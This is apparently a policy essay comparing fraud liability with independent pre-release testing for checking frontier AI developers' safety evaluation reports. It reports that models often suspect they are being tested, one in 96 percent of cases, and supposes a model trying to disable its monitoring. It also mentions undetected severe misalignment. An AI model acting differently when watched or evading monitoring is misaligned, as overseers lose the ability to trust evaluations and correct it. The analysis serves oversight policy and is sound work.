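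The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require continuing outside assessment only for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Even if the assessment cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of the smallest covered company's annual AI spending. Delayed releases and the risk that an assessor leaks secrets are probably larger burdens than the fee.

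Overall, Shavell's factors favor advance checks more strongly for leading AI developers than for small defense suppliers. Developers' superior knowledge does favor liability, but a fraud suit can use it only if someone later proves what the developer knew.

### A report that a model is below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 40 of 100 tasks involved in planning a biological attack. The developer reports that the model completed 22 and is therefore below the threshold. But a skilled user could get it to complete about 55. The developer could have arrived at its figure of 22 in several ways.

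In the simplest case, the test produced a score of 55 and a manager reported 22. The test log contradicts the report, so a jury can find the report false without deciding what makes a good test. If the manager had seen the log, he or she made the false report knowingly. The falsehood was also material to anyone who relied on the threshold, but a False Claims Act suit would still require a connection to a federal payment.

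In another hypothetical case, the testers ran the test twice. The model scored 22 under standard conditions and 46 with more time and better tools, and the developer published only the 22. That score is accurate, so whether the developer made a false or misleading statement depends on how it described the score. "The model scored below 40 in all our tests" would be false, while "The model scored 22 in our standard test" might be a misleading half-truth of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Escobar*.

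The developer could hardly dismiss the 46 as bad luck, because the gap between the two scores is nearly four times the typical random variation if success on each task is independent. But there might be an innocent reason for leaving out the second run, such as a mistake that let the model see the answers. A rule, written before the test, excluding such runs would be a good defense. An email saying "Leave this one out, it puts us over" would be strong evidence of fraud. If the omitted score had been 30, the omission would have been much less material, because the model would have stayed below the threshold.

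Leaving out runs can make even a fairly stable result look safe. If a model has a 43 percent chance of completing each task, slightly above a threshold of 40 percent, a single run has about a 24 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run scores below it is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The developer can then publish only a low-scoring run, and the published score will be genuine.

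Finally, the developer might have tested the model only once, with no tools and one short attempt at each task. The model scored 22 and the developer described the test accurately, so nothing about the figure is false. The conclusion that the model is below the threshold is wrong, but if the developer sincerely believed it, a False Claims Act suit would probably fail. Guidehouse admitted that it had not completed tests its contract required, but no contract or law in this example requires the developer to run a particular test.

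| How the developer got the 22 | Provably false? | Knowing? | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made it up | Yes, the log shows 55 | Yes, if the person reporting it knew the real score | Yes, the real score is above the threshold |
| Left out a run that scored 46 | Depends on what the report says or implies about other runs | Depends on why the developer left it out | Yes, the omitted score is above the threshold |
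| Ran a weak test | The figure is true; "below the threshold" is a mistaken conclusion | Usually not, unless someone had warned the developer | Yes, but materiality alone does not create liability |

A developer that wants a low score can get one by testing weakly and reporting the result honestly, which is cheaper and carries much less legal risk than inventing the score. The model is equally dangerous either way. If the law punished false results more severely without setting a standard for the tests, some developers might test less thoroughly.

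SB 53's reasonableness condition could apply to a weak test in an extreme case, but a court would need some idea of what counts as reasonable testing.

### Why an honest result can mislead

For defense contractors, NIST SP 800-171 provides much of that standard. It lists 110 requirements, and assessors can usually find out whether a company meets one by reading documents, asking employees or looking at a machine. They may argue over details, but they broadly agree on what a requirement such as multifactor authentication means.

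AI evaluators have much less to work with. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about the key risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. This is a problem for outside testing as well as for fraud liability, since an independent assessor with a bad test can be just as wrong as the developer.

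Tests of a model's behavior are harder still. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and calls evaluations for misalignment "still nascent." A model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, whereas an assessor's presence doesn't change whether a laptop has antivirus software.

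The institute's December 2026 report, *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 percent of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. A model can also consider that it might be under test without changing its behavior. But when it considers this in nearly every case, its good behavior is weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

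Suppose a developer runs 500 tests in which a model could try to disable its monitoring, and the model never tries. If every test is informative, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of attempts is below about 0.6 percent. If the developer discounts 480 of the results because the model suspected it was being tested, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent at the same confidence level, but the developer could still truthfully report "0 out of 500."

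Fraud law might still help somewhat if the developer had measured how often the model suspected it was being tested and deliberately left that out of its report, because the report would then start to look like a half-truth. The threat of liability can therefore encourage developers to disclose limitations they know about, but it cannot help with limitations that nobody has noticed.

In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests aimed at the behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. If Anthropic had reported the earlier, reassuring results in good faith, a fraud suit would have had little basis. An outside tester using the same methods might well have missed the problem too.

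### The case for relying on liability

Still, there is a serious case for relying on liability. An outside assessor examines particular models at particular times, while the laws against false statements together cover much more, including bids, customer presentations, published reports and claims about how a developer monitors its internal tests. A developer that passed an assessment would still risk a lawsuit if it lied afterward.

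Liability also makes use of what insiders know. The employee who ran the test that scored 46 knows about it, while an assessor may see only the runs that the developer hands over. Prosecutors say Danielle Hillmer used false plans and staged demonstrations to get a cloud platform past its outside assessors. If they are right, hiring an assessor does not remove the need to punish lies.

Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and a system based on liability needs them only in disputed cases. No regulator has to decide in advance which test is best, so developers can adopt better methods as soon as someone invents them. A developer that keeps good records and discloses the weaknesses of its tests has a strong defense, which gives it a reason to be careful even about risks that no rule mentions.

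Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2024 about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, the company asked legislators not to allow enforcement before harm had occurred and instead to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, because best practices were still developing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further and argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how developers build models. The firm invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light regulation, but the worry that early rules could lock in bad tests is reasonable.

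Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which developers that join a private oversight scheme receive protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The protection would not cover liability under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so a developer that lied about its tests could probably still face a state suit like California's against OpenAI. But the companies most worried about what an overseer would find might decline to join.

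*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear power industry to argue that AI developers should face stricter liability, partly because they can usually prevent losses more cheaply than anyone else. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful and honest, so a weak test would offer no legal protection. This addresses weak testing much better than fraud law does, but it applies only after an accident, and only if the victims can trace their losses to the model.

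### What liability cannot do in time

Delay is a serious weakness of using fraud liability to police AI evaluation results. The cybersecurity suits with known dates took about two to four and a half years to settle. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. If it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people may have made copies that no court can recall.

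Some harms are also too large for any payment to repair. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which favors using tort law to manage AI risks, accepts that lawsuits after the fact cannot prevent every harm and that regulation has to complement them. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that AI's possible harms are so unpredictable that liability is unlikely to make developers fully account for them.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that tort law should be the centerpiece of AI governance. He proposed that courts impose extra damages when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. This would work well if small accidents reliably came first, but it would not help if a catastrophe were the first serious sign of danger. In any case, the fraud laws do not base their penalties on near misses.

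Those penalties are also small compared with what a developer can gain from lying. Suppose an honest score of 55 would delay a release by three months and cost the developer $500 million. A $1 million penalty, even if certain, would not deter the developer from misreporting the score. Fear of prosecution or of losing customers adds to the deterrent, but a lie damages the developer's reputation only if it is discovered.

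Fraud liability also gives AI developers an incentive to say less. After MORSECORP, a developer might worry that a careful internal test will become evidence against it. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a developer can comply with a short summary and drop the details it used to volunteer. A drop in false statements could then result simply from developers publishing less.

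Fraud liability can therefore replace some checks on whether developers describe their tests truthfully, at least where employees are willing to report misstatements, but it cannot replace a check on whether the test was good enough to support releasing a dangerous model.

### Making the developer's own report easier to enforce

Shavell's model suggests combining advance checks with liability. If companies face both a required standard and liability, the standard can be lower than it would be alone, because liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it. But if lawsuits are too unlikely or payments too small, no company does more than the standard requires. Strengthening liability is therefore useful even if the government also checks results in advance.

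A signed certification would be an easy first step. Defense contractors already have to name an official who affirms their compliance. An AI executive could certify that the report includes every completed run of the named tests, explains any exclusions, and discloses every reason the company knows of to think the results understate the danger. Leaving out the run that scored 46 would then make the certification false, whereas without one people could argue over whether the omission was misleading. The certification would do less to address weak testing, but it would make an employee's warning harder to ignore.

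The FRONTIER Act would do part of this. It would require developers to report each catastrophic-risk assessment done under their frameworks, with the results, before or when they release a model. It would also forbid them to knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in that report. But a developer might call the unfavorable run an experiment outside its framework. This ban is also narrower than SB 53's because it requires knowledge. The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets.

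Certifications are much more useful if the supporting records survive. The bill would require developers to keep each compliance audit for as long as they offer a model and for five years afterward. They would also have to keep anything they redact from a published report for at least five years and give the government an unredacted copy, which would reduce the temptation to conceal information by calling it a trade secret. But an audit summarizes someone else's work, so investigators would also need the original test logs, including those from abandoned runs. If developers had to register each test before running it, as researchers often register clinical trials, investigators could easily spot a missing result.

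Random audits could then check the reported results. Suppose a developer reports 40 results, of which four are false, and a government laboratory reruns eight chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one false result is about 61 percent. If only one of the 40 were false, the chance of picking it would be 20 percent. Both are far above the chance that a contractor with a false score will pay a settlement.

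However, rerunning a weak test under the same conditions would only produce another 22, just as recalculating Georgia Tech's score would have produced another 98. To find the problem, the laboratory would have to be free to give the model more time and better tools, which would be outside testing.

### Paying informants

Employees who know about a missing run need a reason to report it. A ban on retaliation is valuable, but at best it leaves them as well off as they were before reporting. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's summary of the later bill lists no whistleblower section.

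Higher penalties would make a reward much more attractive. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a new one. If a court found that a false report violated the law for as long as it stayed on the company's website, the penalty for six months could reach about $180 million. A reward of 10 percent, the low end of what the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, could then reach about $18 million. Ten percent of SB 53's maximum for one violation is $100,000.

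But an informant who could expect 10 percent of a daily penalty might gain $100,000 by waiting another day. A relator in a False Claims Act case has a similar incentive, and delay is much more dangerous if the case concerns a model that can help someone build a weapon. Congress could fix this by basing the reward only on violations up to the day the informant learned of them, or by reducing the reward for anyone who waited.

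Rewards would also attract mistaken accusations. Two evaluators can sincerely disagree about whether a run was flawed, and the prospect of millions of dollars may make one of them too quick to allege fraud. Registered tests and complete logs would expose dishonest developers and also protect honest ones from mistaken accusations.

### Outside testing before release

The main advantage of outside testing over every form of fraud liability is that it can catch a dangerous model before release, without proof that anyone lied. In the example above, a good independent test would have produced a score near 55 whether the developer had made up its score of 22, left out a run or run a weak test.

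Several proposals would require advance checks. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models by either the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or licensed private organizations. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking that rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

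Some states are also adopting or considering independent checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, and IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies this as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added to an economic development bill a requirement for independent catastrophic-risk testing of the most powerful models. The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027, to agree, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

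CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed required outside safety reviews. Large companies may find such rules easier to comply with than smaller rivals do, but the executive's endorsement still weakens the claim that outside review is unworkable.

The FRONTIER Act is less strict than its supporters' language might suggest. The developer itself would write the report that accompanies a new model. The licensed assessor would monitor the developer continuously but would have to report only once every six months, so a model could be on sale for months before an assessor's report covered it. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

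The bill addresses some of the problems with outside assessors. FedRAMP's assessors sometimes shared criticisms privately instead of putting them in their official reports. Under the bill, the assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The assessor would also risk losing its license if it approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These safeguards are sensible, but the developer would still choose the assessor.

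An outside assessor can establish more with greater access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks, in which the auditor can use several versions of a model but gets limited internal information. The highest is continuous verification, with enough access to the company's systems and hardware to detect active deception.

A short audit could reveal that the developer's test was too weak, because the auditor could run a stronger one. It would be much worse at finding results that the developer had deliberately hidden. Fraud liability tends to be better suited to deliberate concealment than to weak tests, which is a good reason to use it alongside a modest audit. Continuous verification would rely less on liability, but no developer is likely to welcome the access it requires, and few outsiders currently have the skills to use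 that access.

Voluntary testing is a poor substitute because the developer can stop at any time. Anthropic had worked with the UK AI Security Institute before, but it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which produced the 96 percent figure.

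That figure is also a reason not to make a single pre-release test the only safeguard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, proposes letting developers design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports can show that an earlier, reassuring evaluation result was wrong, and a developer that keeps citing that result after the incident can no longer say it did not know.
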